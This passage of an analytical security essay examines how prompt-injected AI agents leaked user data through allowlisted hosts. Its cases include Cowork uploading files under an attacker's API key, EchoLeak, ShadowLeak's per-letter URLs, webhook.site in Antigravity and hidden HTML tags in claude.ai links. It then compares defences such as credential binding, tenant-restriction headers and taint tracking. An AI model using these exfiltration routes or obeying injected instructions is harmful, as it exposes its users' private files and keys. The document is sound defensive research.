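| Claude Cowork | api.anthropic.com | File storage | Public 14 January 2026 | Stressed the user's duty to watch Claude | Proxy that checks the session's token |
| Claude.ai chat | api.anthropic.com | File storage | Public 18 March 2026 | Fixed the injection flaw | In progress at publication |
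| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | `*.teams.microsoft.com`, `*.sharepoint.com` | Fetching outside addresses | Reported January 2025 | Made partial repairs in April | Server-side fix in May 2025 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (SearchLeak) | `*.bing.com` | Search by image | Public 2026 | Not known | Server-side fix |
| GitHub's connector for AI models | GitHub | Public pull requests | Public by 26 May 2025 | Not known | Not known |
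| Salesforce Agentforce | `*.my-salesforce-cms.com` | None (the domain had expired) | Public by 26 September 2025 | Corrected its list | New check on links the agent writes |
| Google Antigravity | webhook.site | Logging requests for anyone | Public by 25 November 2025 | Called it a known issue | Google said it was working on one |
| Superhuman | docs.google.com | Google Forms | Public by 12 January 2026 | Treated it as urgent | Fixed |

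GitHub's case fits the definition only loosely, because no allowlist was involved. GitHub's connector gives a model access to a user's projects and was built to reach only GitHub. A planted bug report led the model to publish the names of private projects there, in a pull request (a proposed change) that anyone could read.

OpenAI has no row because the ChatGPT leaks discussed below used addresses the attacker supplied. Its coding agent, Codex, had a default list of 71 domains in June 2025, and Willison warned at the time that any of them might let data out.

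### Anthropic's replies, October 2025 to May 2026

Rehberger sent Anthropic his report on the code interpreter through HackerOne, a service that handles bug reports for software companies. According to Embrace The Red, Anthropic closed it an hour later, calling the issue a matter of model safety and "explicitly out of scope" under its policy. Rehberger argued that it was a security vulnerability because the default network settings had let the data out. On 30 October, after he had published his findings, Anthropic confirmed that such flaws were in scope and blamed a "process hiccup" for the closure. SecurityWeek asked Anthropic whether it planned a mitigation but reported no answer.

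So by the end of October Anthropic had changed the classification but apparently left the upload route as it was. Cowork launched 74 days later, on 12 January 2026, and within two days PromptArmor showed that the same upload worked there. PromptArmor said Anthropic had acknowledged the earlier flaw but not fixed it. It also pointed out that Anthropic told Cowork users to keep sensitive files away from the agent while encouraging them to let it organise their desktops.

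In its first reply on Cowork, Anthropic also stressed that users should monitor the agent, Apostol (2026) reported on 16 January in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. By then the company had confirmed plans to update Cowork's virtual machine to limit its access to sensitive files and change how it worked with the API. At launch, only people paying $100 or $200 a month could use Cowork. On 16 January, Anthropic opened it to subscribers on its $20 plan, according to Willison (2026). Neither Apostol nor Willison specifies whether the update had arrived before the wider release.

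The upload route turned up again in March, this time in ordinary Claude chats. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes an attack that the security firm Oasis devised, which began with a link to claude.ai. Such links can fill in a prompt for the user, and the researchers found they could add HTML tags that the text box didn't display but Claude still read. A user who pressed Enter on a harmless-looking prompt also submitted hidden instructions to search past conversations and upload the results with the attacker's key. Anthropic fixed the hidden-tag flaw before Oasis published, but was still working on the upload route nearly five months after Rehberger had reported it.

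Oasis also found a way to spread the link through search advertisements. Google checks an advertisement's address by its host name, and claude.com had an open redirect, so an attacker could buy an advertisement that displayed a genuine claude.com address but sent anyone who clicked it to the prepared prompt. Much like the sandbox's check, Google's check approved the host without controlling the final destination.

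In May 2026 Anthropic published its account of the Cowork incident. It conceded that it had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and that its custom allowlist proxy had failed while the standard isolation software around it worked. It also wrote that the model's own defences couldn't have helped, because the attack contained nothing unusual for them to detect. That claim is too strong, since Claude had often refused Rehberger's instructions. Still, Anthropic had reversed its position since October, when it closed the first report as a problem with the model.

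The account lists the incident under "Risk we missed" and doesn't mention Rehberger's report there, although Anthropic had accepted the report as a valid security issue more than ten weeks before Cowork's launch. The people who designed Cowork's network rules either didn't know about the report or knew and released the product anyway. No vendor has published the internal records that would settle such a question, so the explanations below can only be tested against public statements and dates.

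### Hosts the vendor runs itself

One explanation is that a product has to call its maker's API, so vendors add the API's host to the allowlist without asking what else that host can do. Anthropic says Cowork can't function without calling the company's API. In Cowork's original design, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, so every prompt to the model had to pass through the machine's network controls.

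However, nobody has documented that a review was missing. Willison (2025) noted in *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter* that Anthropic, when it released the feature, said it had tested the feature's security and would continue to do so. The testers may have overlooked the risk from another customer's key, or they may have judged it acceptable.

The code interpreter's need for the API is also less obvious. Its sandbox runs code that Claude has written, while the model itself presumably runs elsewhere and can answer the user without the sandbox contacting api.anthropic.com. Although the setting was called "Package managers only", the published allowlist had a separate "Anthropic Services" group with the API and an address for usage statistics. It looks as if someone added the company's own services as a matter of routine, but this is a guess from the list's layout.

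In seven of the nine cases in the table, the host belonged to the product's vendor or, for Salesforce, apparently once had. Vendors may examine their own hosts less carefully than other people's, but the pattern might appear even if they examined every host equally, because their lists can consist mostly of their own services. For example, most entries on the list of allowed image hosts that failed in EchoLeak were Microsoft's.

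The other two cases need a different explanation. Superhuman's Content Security Policy allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. A form can record answers contained in the address of a GET request, so loading an "image" from a crafted address submitted the contents of the user's emails to the attacker's form. Whoever approved docs.google.com could easily have overlooked this. OpenAI recommends that Codex users allow only GET requests, but that rule would not have blocked this request either.

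Google's allowlist entry is harder to explain by a hidden function. Antigravity is a programming environment whose agent can use a web browser, and the browser's default allowlist included webhook.site. That site gives anyone an address and shows them whatever is sent there. Willison describes how PromptArmor exploited this with a web page that posed as an integration guide. The page contained instructions for the agent to collect pieces of code and the user's Amazon cloud keys, put them in a webhook.site address and open that address. Developers use such sites to test programs that send notifications, which is probably why Google listed it. But the site's purpose is to receive data for anyone, so even a short review should have found the problem.

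### Who controls the host and who controls the account

Another explanation is that companies split the work between teams. Network staff maintain the lists of hosts, while an application's developers manage its accounts and keys. A network engineer may consider the job finished once traffic goes only to approved hosts, and a developer may assume that the network controls will stop any theft.

This is a plausible inference, especially for companies that buy agents and run them behind an existing firewall, but none of the vendors has publicly described such a division.

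Anthropic does document a technical version of the same split. Its API servers could read the key but had no data showing that a request came from Cowork. The virtual machine had that data but checked only the host. The same gap would have existed even if one person had built both parts.

### How vendors classify the reports

In an attack through an approved host, the model follows instructions in a stranger's text, and the network rule lets the data out. A vendor can file the bug report under either fault, but if it files it under the model, it may never ask the people responsible for the network rule to change it.

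The October report is the best-documented example because Rehberger published Anthropic's reply, but Willison records others. Google listed data theft through Antigravity's browser agent among its "known issues", so researchers could not earn a reward for reporting it, although Google said it was working on a fix. When another researcher reported that Antigravity could leak data through images, Google called this intended behaviour. xAI closed Rehberger's reports about its chatbot Grok as "Informational" after weeks of questions. Not all of these reports involved an approved host, but they show that vendors often don't treat prompt injection as an ordinary vulnerability.

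Vendors have such rules because anyone with patience can find another wording that a model will obey, and paying for each one would produce many reports and few repairs. The rules fail when a report also identifies a fixed path out of the sandbox, because the vendor can close that path whatever the wording.

Classification can't explain every case on record, though. Anthropic corrected its decision after five days, but Cowork still launched with the same route open. Superhuman and Salesforce apparently raised no such objection and repaired their products. At most, the October decision delayed Anthropic by a few days and discouraged some researchers from reporting similar flaws.

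### Repairs that leave the rule in place

A vendor can accept every report and still leave the underlying fault in place. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) interviews Elad Meged of Novee Security, who repeatedly broke an Anthropic product that runs Claude Code automatically on software projects. In each round, Anthropic paid him and fixed the specific hole he had found. He learned from the fix where the boundary had moved and looked there next. By the last round, he was recovering secrets without any connection to a server of his own.

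Meged praised the payments but thought they were misleading. Each payment covers one bug, so a vendor can consider that bug closed without changing the design that produced it. In his account, an agent's software decides early that a domain is "pre-approved", and later steps rely on that decision without rechecking it. Meged builds automated attack tools, so he has a commercial interest in the view that such flaws keep returning, but he describes several rounds against one product and related failures in products from Google and OpenAI.

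OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to prevent leaks by limiting which web addresses the model may open, and researchers got around both limits in nearly the same way. In the ShadowLeak attack, researchers at the security firm Radware used an email to instruct ChatGPT to add private data to an address on the attacker's server. OpenAI then forbade ChatGPT to alter addresses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, Radware's Zvika Babo got around this by supplying a ready-made address for each letter and digit and having ChatGPT open them in the order that spelled out the data. He reported this in September 2025, OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, and Radware published it on 8 January 2026.

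Anthropic built a similar restriction into Claude's tool for reading web pages, which it released in September 2025. The tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on pages it had already read. Ayush Paul built a website that linked to one page per letter and told Claude to find the user's profile by following the letters. Paul could then read the user's name, home city and employer in the site's log. Willison wrote about the attack in July 2026, six months after Radware's publication. By then Anthropic had stopped the tool from following links on the pages it read. Anthropic said it paid no reward because it had already found the problem internally.

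In both cases, the rule limited which addresses the model could open, but the attacker still controlled the server that received the requests. Although neither attack needed an approved host, the rules had a flaw similar to that of a host allowlist, because they did not check who would read the data.

Microsoft's record fits this explanation too. SearchLeak worked through another entry on Copilot's allowlist, so when Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, it evidently did not remove every host that could fetch outside addresses.

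Some vendors fixed more than the reported flaw. Salesforce checked its whole allowlist after researchers bought the expired domain, then added a separate control on the links its agent could produce. Anthropic changed Cowork's rule from allowing a host to allowing it only with the current session's token, which also covers functions nobody has misused yet. The public record shows that other vendors made narrow repairs, but not why they did. A narrow repair may be the fastest one to release while a vendor works on something better.

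### Old lists in new products

PromptArmor presented the Cowork flaw as an extension of the one in Claude's code interpreter, which suggests that Anthropic reused the old allowlist, though Anthropic hasn't said so. Cowork needed access to Anthropic's API anyway, so a developer who had never seen the old list would have added the same host.

Haste may have played a part. According to The Decoder, Anthropic advertised that Claude Code wrote all of Cowork in only a week and a half. A team working that fast would probably reuse what it could and have little time to ask about old bug reports. But we can't tell from the schedule what the team did with the list.

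There is also some evidence that later products can avoid this flaw. *Inside Claude Tag for Slack*, by derivai, examines a newer Anthropic agent that people use through the chat service Slack. It reports that the agent's proxy decrypted every outgoing web request, including those to Anthropic's own API at api.anthropic.com, and checked each one against a policy. This is one outsider's test, and a proxy that decrypts a request doesn't necessarily check the key.

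### Whether vendors knew and accepted the risk

Vendors may have chosen to accept the repeated flaw, though all these explanations treat it as a failure. A coding agent that can't reach GitHub or a package registry is much less useful, so a vendor could reasonably decide to allow those hosts, warn users and accept that some data might leak.

The vendors' own warnings support this. When Anthropic launched the code interpreter on 9 September 2025, it told users that the feature's internet access "may put your data at risk". Its help article described how hidden instructions could make Claude read private data and leak it through a network request from the sandbox. Willison found the full allowlist on the same help page. All of this was public 46 days before Rehberger's report. Willison guessed that Anthropic had kept the warning because it knew how many ways data could leave through github.com.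 He thought it was unfair to make users watch for the attack but wasn't sure what more the company could do.

OpenAI warned that turning on Codex's internet access could expose code and secrets, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "complex tradeoffs" when he announced the feature. Google's public list of known issues is even clearer evidence that a vendor accepted the risk, because the company acknowledged there that injected instructions could steal data through Antigravity's browser and kept the product available.

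This explanation is convincing for github.com. The agent needs the host, the danger is well known, and no simple rule separates useful requests from harmful ones. The explanation is much weaker for api.anthropic.com. Cowork's own requests carry a token issued to its session, so rejecting other people's keys would have had almost no effect on ordinary users. A vendor that had weighed this risk would have had little reason to accept it, apart from the time needed to build the check. Anthropic's early warnings covered data leaving through the network, but they did not mention a stranger's key or identify the company's own API as a way out.

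A later document shows that confusion about the cause can persist despite general warnings. In the May 2026 version of its *Sandboxing* documentation, Anthropic promised that a manipulated Claude Code "cannot exfiltrate data to attacker-controlled servers", but warned further down the page that allowing github.com could create paths for exfiltration. Both statements can be true because GitHub's servers don't belong to the attacker, but a user who wants to know whether private code can be stolen gets two different answers.

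The stated reason for the warning was domain fronting, in which a program names an approved host but reaches a different machine behind it. The suggested remedy was a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic. Domain fronting is a real danger, but an attacker with a GitHub account doesn't need it, so a user who followed the advice and checked only that each request really went to GitHub would still be exposed.

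So Anthropic probably knew in September 2025 that its allowlist could leak, but had overlooked the route through its own API. That oversight can't fully explain the flaw in Cowork, because Rehberger had shown the company the route by the time Cowork was released. Anthropic may have decided to release Cowork first and repair it later, which would fit its description of Cowork as a "research preview with unique risks". But the heading "Risk we missed" fits better with a report that never reached the right team.

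## What host lists do stop, and what checking the recipient requires

Most of the attackers in these cases used an approved host because the filter had blocked the easier route of sending the data straight to their own servers. In EchoLeak, for instance, Aim Labs looked for a relay only after the browser had blocked an image from Aim Labs' own server. Two papers from 2026 tested how well a host list blocks the direct route when an agent has already fallen for an attack.

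*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple agent running on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. A user asked the agent to summarise a web page, and the agent's software put the page's text into the model's context next to a secret key. The page contained an instruction to send the key to the attacker's server. In 423 of 480 runs (88%), the agent contacted that server, and in 95% of those cases the summary gave the user no sign of it. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

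The researchers then took a version of the attack that had always worked and ran it 30 times against each of several defences. The table gives some of their rates as numbers of runs.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send the key | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Stricter system prompt | 20 | 20 |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Stricter prompt and tags | 17 | 17 |
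| Host allowlist | 30 | 0 |

The stricter system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) told the model to treat web content as data and never as commands. It cut the rate of leaking requests from 1.0 to 0.667. With the allowlist, the model obeyed the attacker in all 30 runs, but no request got out. The best argument for a host list is that it still works after an attacker has completely fooled the model.

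The result depends on where the attacker's server was. The allowlist had four names, three from a made-up company plus example.com. The attacker collected the data at evil-collector.net, a name Lan and colleagues chose because no reasonable allowlist would include it. The attacker had no account on an approved host, so the test could not have shown whether data can reach an unapproved recipient through an approved host. The researchers accept that real allowlists are harder to get right, and mention compromised sites, hijacked subdomains and open redirects. They don't mention an ordinary customer account on an approved host, which is easier to get than any of these.

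Lan and colleagues also report that two filters that search outgoing addresses for secrets cut the leaks to zero. But the agent tried to send the key in only 7 of 30 runs with the first filter and in none with the second. They suggest that the model avoided suspicious text because it was being monitored. That is hard to believe, since the filters read an address only after the model has written it. The allowlist result doesn't have this problem of few attempts.

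### A zero that follows from the definition

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) supports host lists by showing how easily the alternatives fail. The agent in the study held an invented secret token and a rule that the token could go to only one trusted host. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, resisted ten plainly worded kinds of attack in every trial. But when a web page described the token as a signature that the request had to include, the model sent it to the attacker in all 20 trials. The success rate ranged from 0% to 100% when the page was reworded, and Rahman and Kim calculated that an attacker who tried three versions would succeed about 96% of the time.

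The model also sent the token to a server whose name, api.internal.trusted.collector.example, imitated the trusted host's, in 70% of trials. A filter that compares the whole host name would reject that name.

Other defences depended on details an attacker can change. A rule against revealing the token "in any form" stopped the reworded attacks on GPT-4o, but a version that named particular methods and left out those three words let through 49%. A guard that searched outgoing requests for the token, and could undo several common encodings, missed it every time the page asked for ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet. A host list doesn't depend on a request's contents, so encoding the token or splitting it across several requests doesn't change which requests it blocks.

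Rahman and Kim therefore count destination lists among the few robust defences, but they also say that the list's 0% leak rate holds "by construction". In their comparison of defences, they counted a request as a leak if it carried the token to a host other than the trusted one, and the list blocks exactly those requests. They leave for later work the harder case of a token that has to go to one host but must not go to another. Neither paper tests the still harder case of a token that may go to one account on a host but not to another account on the same host.

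Rahman and Kim's other robust defence divides the agent in two. A planner chooses the tool call without seeing the web page, and a reader summarises the page without seeing the secret. The reworded attacks failed in all 80 trials, and nine of ten harmless summaries were still correct. This design could help even when the attacker has an account on the approved host, because the page's author can't get a key into the planner's request. But they tested it on a task where the plan didn't depend on the page. An agent that compares a client's ledger with a supplier's invoice needs to see the private and untrusted text together.

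### What the phishing exercise adds

In an internal phishing exercise at Anthropic, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only egress and file controls would have prevented this. Its model-level defences check for departures from what the user wants, so they had nothing to detect when the user pasted in the prompt. Anthropic added that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing.

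The exercise is strong evidence that the model can't be the only defence. It is weaker evidence for host lists, because Anthropic doesn't report a run with an egress rule switched on and describes the attacker's address only as an "external endpoint". A host list would have stopped the upload if that address was on an unlisted host. If the researcher had collected the credentials in Amazon storage instead, a list that includes `*.amazonaws.com`, as the default one for Claude Code on the web does, would have let them through. Blocking Claude from opening the credential files would have worked in either case.

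A test of the mismatch needs at least four conditions, combining two destinations with two filters. The attacker collects the data either on an unlisted server or in their own account on an approved host, and the filter checks either the host alone or both the host and the account. Lan and colleagues, and Rahman and Kim, covered only the unlisted server with a host-only filter. The Files API demonstrations covered the attacker's account with a host-only filter, and the data got out.

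### From every account to one

A filter can check the account by looking at the credential in each request. Let P(h, k) be everyone who can read data sent to host h with credential k. Under a host list, an injected instruction can supply any credential, so for a host that requires one,

P(h) = the union of P(h, k) over every credential k that the host accepts.

Credential binding means letting a request pass only if it carries the credential issued to that agent session. If s(h) is the session's credential for host h, the filter permits a request when its host is on the list L and its credential is s(h). The data then stays among the trusted recipients T if

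P(h, s(h)) ⊆ T for every host h in L.

For the accounting firm's storage service, this makes all the difference. P(api.filebox.example) contained every Filebox customer, but

P(api.filebox.example, the firm's key) = {Filebox's operator} ∪ {the twelve staff},

which lies inside T, provided that Filebox has no function for sharing or forwarding files. For the public code host, binding changes much less. P(code.example, the firm's key) still includes anyone with a web browser, because the firm's own account can publish there.

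### How Anthropic repaired Cowork

After PromptArmor showed that Cowork would upload files under a stranger's key, Anthropic added credential binding for its own API. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, which receives a token for that session. The token has fewer permissions than the user's login, which stays on the user's computer outside the virtual machine. Anthropic can revoke the token without affecting that login.

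When code in the virtual machine contacts api.anthropic.com, a decrypting proxy checks the request for the session's token. The proxy forwards the request if it carries that token but rejects it if it carries a key from a planted document, so the file in a rejected request never leaves the machine.

The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address. It needs a separate rule for these headers because a request containing them could carry the correct token and still use Anthropic's servers as a relay, much as SearchLeak used Bing's. Anthropic doesn't name the headers.

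Anthropic put the proxy on the user's side because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other program's, and so had no way to determine whose key a request should carry.

In March 2026, Pluto Security, an outside firm, analyzed the macOS version of Cowork. To read an encrypted connection, a proxy has to replace the real certificate with its own. Inside the virtual machine, Pluto found a substitute certificate for api.anthropic.com, but genuine public certificates for github.com, pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org and registry.npmjs.org. The proxy could therefore check only the names of those four hosts, not the data sent to them.

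At that time, the repair covered only one host. If a planted document contained the attacker's own key for another host, the proxy could not detect it. Pluto doesn't report trying this, and Anthropic's statement is the only evidence that the proxy rejects foreign keys. Oasis reported in the same month that Anthropic was still working on the upload route in ordinary Claude chats, so the company seems to have repaired the two products separately.

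Anthropic says the decrypting proxy runs inside the virtual machine, while Pluto says it runs outside, on the user's computer. Pluto's evidence fits Anthropic's description better, because the substitute certificate carries the name of a background program that Pluto found inside the virtual machine. The location matters because an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine could tamper with a proxy inside it. The separate proxy that checks host names runs outside, so it should survive such a takeover.

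### Letting the service refuse other accounts

A server can check the account if the customer's network specifies which accounts to accept. Several cloud services offer this, mainly so that companies can stop employees from using personal accounts at work. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes how it works for Claude. The company's proxy adds a header to each request, listing the organisations that people on its network may use. Anthropic's server refuses the request if the organisation that owns the credential isn't on the list. The check covers API keys as well as ordinary logins.

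This should also stop an agent on the company's network from uploading files under an attacker's key. The attacker's organisation isn't in the header, so the server would reject the upload. This check doesn't depend on whether the request came from Cowork.

The proxy must not let the agent set this header, because an injected instruction could then add the attacker's organisation to the list. Anthropic says the version for US government customers requires the proxy to remove any such header it receives and set its own. In the commercial version, the server returns an error if the header appears twice. The header can only narrow access, since the user still needs a valid credential for one of the listed organisations.

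Entra Diff's *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows similar headers for ChatGPT, GitHub, Google Workspace, Slack and Dropbox. Each has its own header name, and the value may be a workspace, an enterprise, a team or a list of domains. An administrator who relies on these headers should test the functions an agent can reach. Slack's incoming webhooks, for example, don't require a user login, so a restriction on logins might not cover them.

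These headers restrict an agent to an organisation, whereas Cowork's proxy restricts it to one session's token. They also depend on a network the customer controls. A company can add the header to traffic from an agent on an employee's laptop, but not to traffic from a sandbox on the vendor's servers, because that traffic never passes through the company's proxy. Claude's version is available only to Enterprise customers and organisations that use the API, so someone with a personal subscription has to rely on the vendor.

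### How websites moved from hosts to nonces

Website owners have been through a similar change with scripts. After finding that attackers could bypass most CSP host lists, Google's researchers recommended nonces in 2016. A nonce is a random value that the web server creates afresh each time it sends a page. The server puts it in the policy and in each script tag that it writes:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'nonce-k81xQz'

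<script nonce="k81xQz" src="https://weather.example/app.js"></script>
```

The browser runs this script because the two values match, which shows that the site's server marked it. The browser doesn't check the script's host. An attacker who inserts a tag for another script on weather.example can't guess the nonce (a real one is much longer), so the browser ignores the tag.

Scripts often load further scripts, and the tags they create may lack the nonce. The strict-dynamic setting solves this by letting an approved script load others, and it makes the browser ignore the list of script hosts. Google Maps Activities switched to this kind of policy and had needed no further changes when the researchers published their report.

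A nonce and a session token are both values that an outsider can't guess. Someone who inserts text into a web page can't use the page's nonce, but an agent can use its own session token for anyone who persuades it to. Lan and colleagues describe such an agent as a confused deputy, a standard term for a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own legitimate authority. The token therefore doesn't prove that the user wanted the request, and it protects the data only because it also determines which account receives the data.

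strict-dynamic has a confused deputy of its own. If an approved script builds the address of another script from text that an attacker controls, the browser will load whatever the attacker chose.

Nonces also don't limit where scripts can send data. A page that uses nonces still needs a host list for that, and an entry for Google Analytics on that list admits every Analytics account.

The table shows how widely websites had adopted the two features in 2018 and in the most recent surveys. The 2018 figures come from the archive study by Roth and colleagues. The 2025 figures come from HTTP Archive's yearly survey, the Web Almanac (2025), which used a crawl from July 2025. The 2026 figures come from Report URI.

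| Date | What the researchers counted | Nonces | strict-dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 478 popular sites that restricted scripts | 24 (5%) | 8 (under 2%) |
| July 2025 | Sites with a rule for scripts | About 20% | About 10% |
| June 2026 | All 170,057 policies found | 41,936 (24.7%) | 2,774 (1.6%) |

Nonces have clearly become more common, but the recent figures are hard to reconcile. Report URI included policies without any script rule, which should make both of its shares lower than HTTP Archive's. Its share for strict-dynamic is much lower, but its share for nonces is higher. The two crawls must have covered rather different sites, so we can't safely say whether the use of strict-dynamic rose or fell between them.

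Even on the higher figures, most sites with a policy don't use nonces a decade after Google's researchers recommended them. One reason is that a nonce can mark a script tag but not an event handler, which is code attached to something like a button. Roth and colleagues found event handlers on the start pages of 180 of the 378 sites that allowed unmarked inline scripts in December 2018. Those 180 sites would have had to rewrite this code before switching to nonces. According to Report URI, a site has to know every inline script it runs before it can remove the permission for them, and a mistake breaks a page.

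Report URI also found that many kinds of web security protections spread when large infrastructure companies switch them on by default and stall when each site has to configure them. Credential binding for agents will probably follow the same pattern. Few customers are likely to build it, but many would get it if vendors included it, as Anthropic did in Cowork.

### What checking the credential costs

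The proxy has to decrypt the traffic, so it can read everything the agent sends, including passwords and keys. An attacker who took over the proxy could read it too. Cowork reduces one part of this risk by creating, each time the virtual machine starts, a new certificate authority to issue the substitute certificates. According to Pluto, Cowork keeps the authority's private key only in memory.

Some programs reject substitute certificates. Pluto notes that Python software with its own built-in list of certificate authorities can still connect to PyPI from inside Cowork, because the proxy doesn't decrypt that connection. If Anthropic extended decryption to PyPI, those programs would fail until someone changed their settings. Cowork's non-technical users probably couldn't do that themselves, so Anthropic would have to make the change in the virtual machine's software.

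Whoever writes the rules must also know how each service accepts credentials. A credential may be in any of several headers, in the path or in the body, and a service may accept more than one kind. If a request carries the session's token in one header and the attacker's key in another, a proxy that only checks for the correct token would pass it, and the server might then use the attacker's key. The proxy therefore has to reject or remove every other credential, in every place where the service accepts one.

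This was manageable for Anthropic because it wrote the API and needed rules for only one host. The default list for Claude Code on the web has about 48 entries that are open to strangers, and some, such as `*.amazonaws.com`, cover many services with different ways of identifying customers. Someone would have to update the rules whenever one of those services added a login method or a function that fetches addresses. A proxy could block any request it doesn't recognise, but then a change to a service could stop the agent from working.

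Each rule also adds custom software that could fail, as Anthropic's own proxy did before the repair. Pluto found that the part of the proxy that decrypts traffic uses an existing open-source library, so Anthropic didn't write all of it from scratch.

Binding also blocks some legitimate work. A developer might ask an agent to test a program with a customer's API key, or to move files between two accounts that belong to the same company. A strict check would reject both, and allowing them would require a list of permitted accounts. Anthropic's restriction header accepts up to 500 organisations, and its examples include a company that works with partners. Such a list can grow as a host list can, but each entry admits one organisation instead of everyone with an account on a host.

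An administrator could find out which exceptions are necessary by first running the check without blocking anything, as websites do with CSP's report-only mode. The proxy would record each request that carried an unexpected credential, and the administrator could approve the accounts the agent needs. Data could still leak during this trial, so it makes more sense for a company's first tests than for an agent already reading private files.

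### What remains open

The table compares four controls against the main ways data can leave. It assumes that each control works as intended and that all of the agent's traffic passes through that control.

| Control | Attacker's own server | Attacker's account on an approved host | Relay on an approved host | Public page on an approved host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host list | Blocks | Allows | Allows | Allows |
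| Host list with credential binding | Blocks | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| Host list with an account header | Blocks | Blocks if the service supports it | Allows | Allows |
| Keeping the data away from the agent | Nothing to send | Nothing to send | Nothing to send | Nothing to send |

Relays stay open because a request to one can carry the user's own credential and still send data to the attacker's server. Anthropic could block server-side fetches in Cowork because it knew how its API triggered them. For another company's service, an administrator would first have to find the functions that fetch addresses. If the agent doesn't need those functions, blocking them is simpler than checking each address.

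For public pages, the most useful safeguard is to limit what the credential permits. An agent whose token gives it read-only access to one project can't publish a ledger, even if it tries. But an agent that has to answer bug reports in public needs write access, so it can't work with such a token.

With credential binding, data can also reach people in the correct account who should not see it. If an agent working for the payroll department uploads salaries to an Anthropic workspace that the whole company shares, the token is correct, but most of the readers are not entitled to the data. In the notation above, P(h, s(h)) includes people outside T. The company needs a workspace with fewer members or a narrower token.

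If code in the sandbox can read the token, an injected instruction could make the agent send it to an attacker through a host that the proxy doesn't decrypt, and the attacker could then try to use it elsewhere. Cowork's token has limited permissions and belongs to one session, which reduces the damage. A safer design keeps the real credential in the proxy, which adds it to each outgoing request, so the agent never holds it. Claude Code has an experimental decryption setting for this purpose.

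Some traffic doesn't pass through the proxy. Cowork can control the user's own Chrome browser, which runs outside the virtual machine and uses the user's existing logins. Pluto points out that the virtual machine's network controls don't apply there. If an injected instruction works through the browser, neither the host list nor the token check applies, and the instruction is restricted only by whatever limits the browser tools have.

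Rahman and Kim suggest taint tracking for cases that network rules can't settle, as do Lan and colleagues. Taint tracking labels data when it enters the agent and keeps the label on anything produced from it. Rahman and Kim would label secrets and stop any output derived from them, even if the model had encoded it. Lan and colleagues would label text from untrusted pages and stop it from influencing network requests. Either approach could in principle block a relay or a public post that carries the correct credential, but neither paper tests this.

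A model's output can depend on everything in its context, and nobody can reliably tell which parts affected a given sentence. A cautious system would therefore have to put the label on everything the model writes after reading the labelled text, so it would also block many harmless requests.
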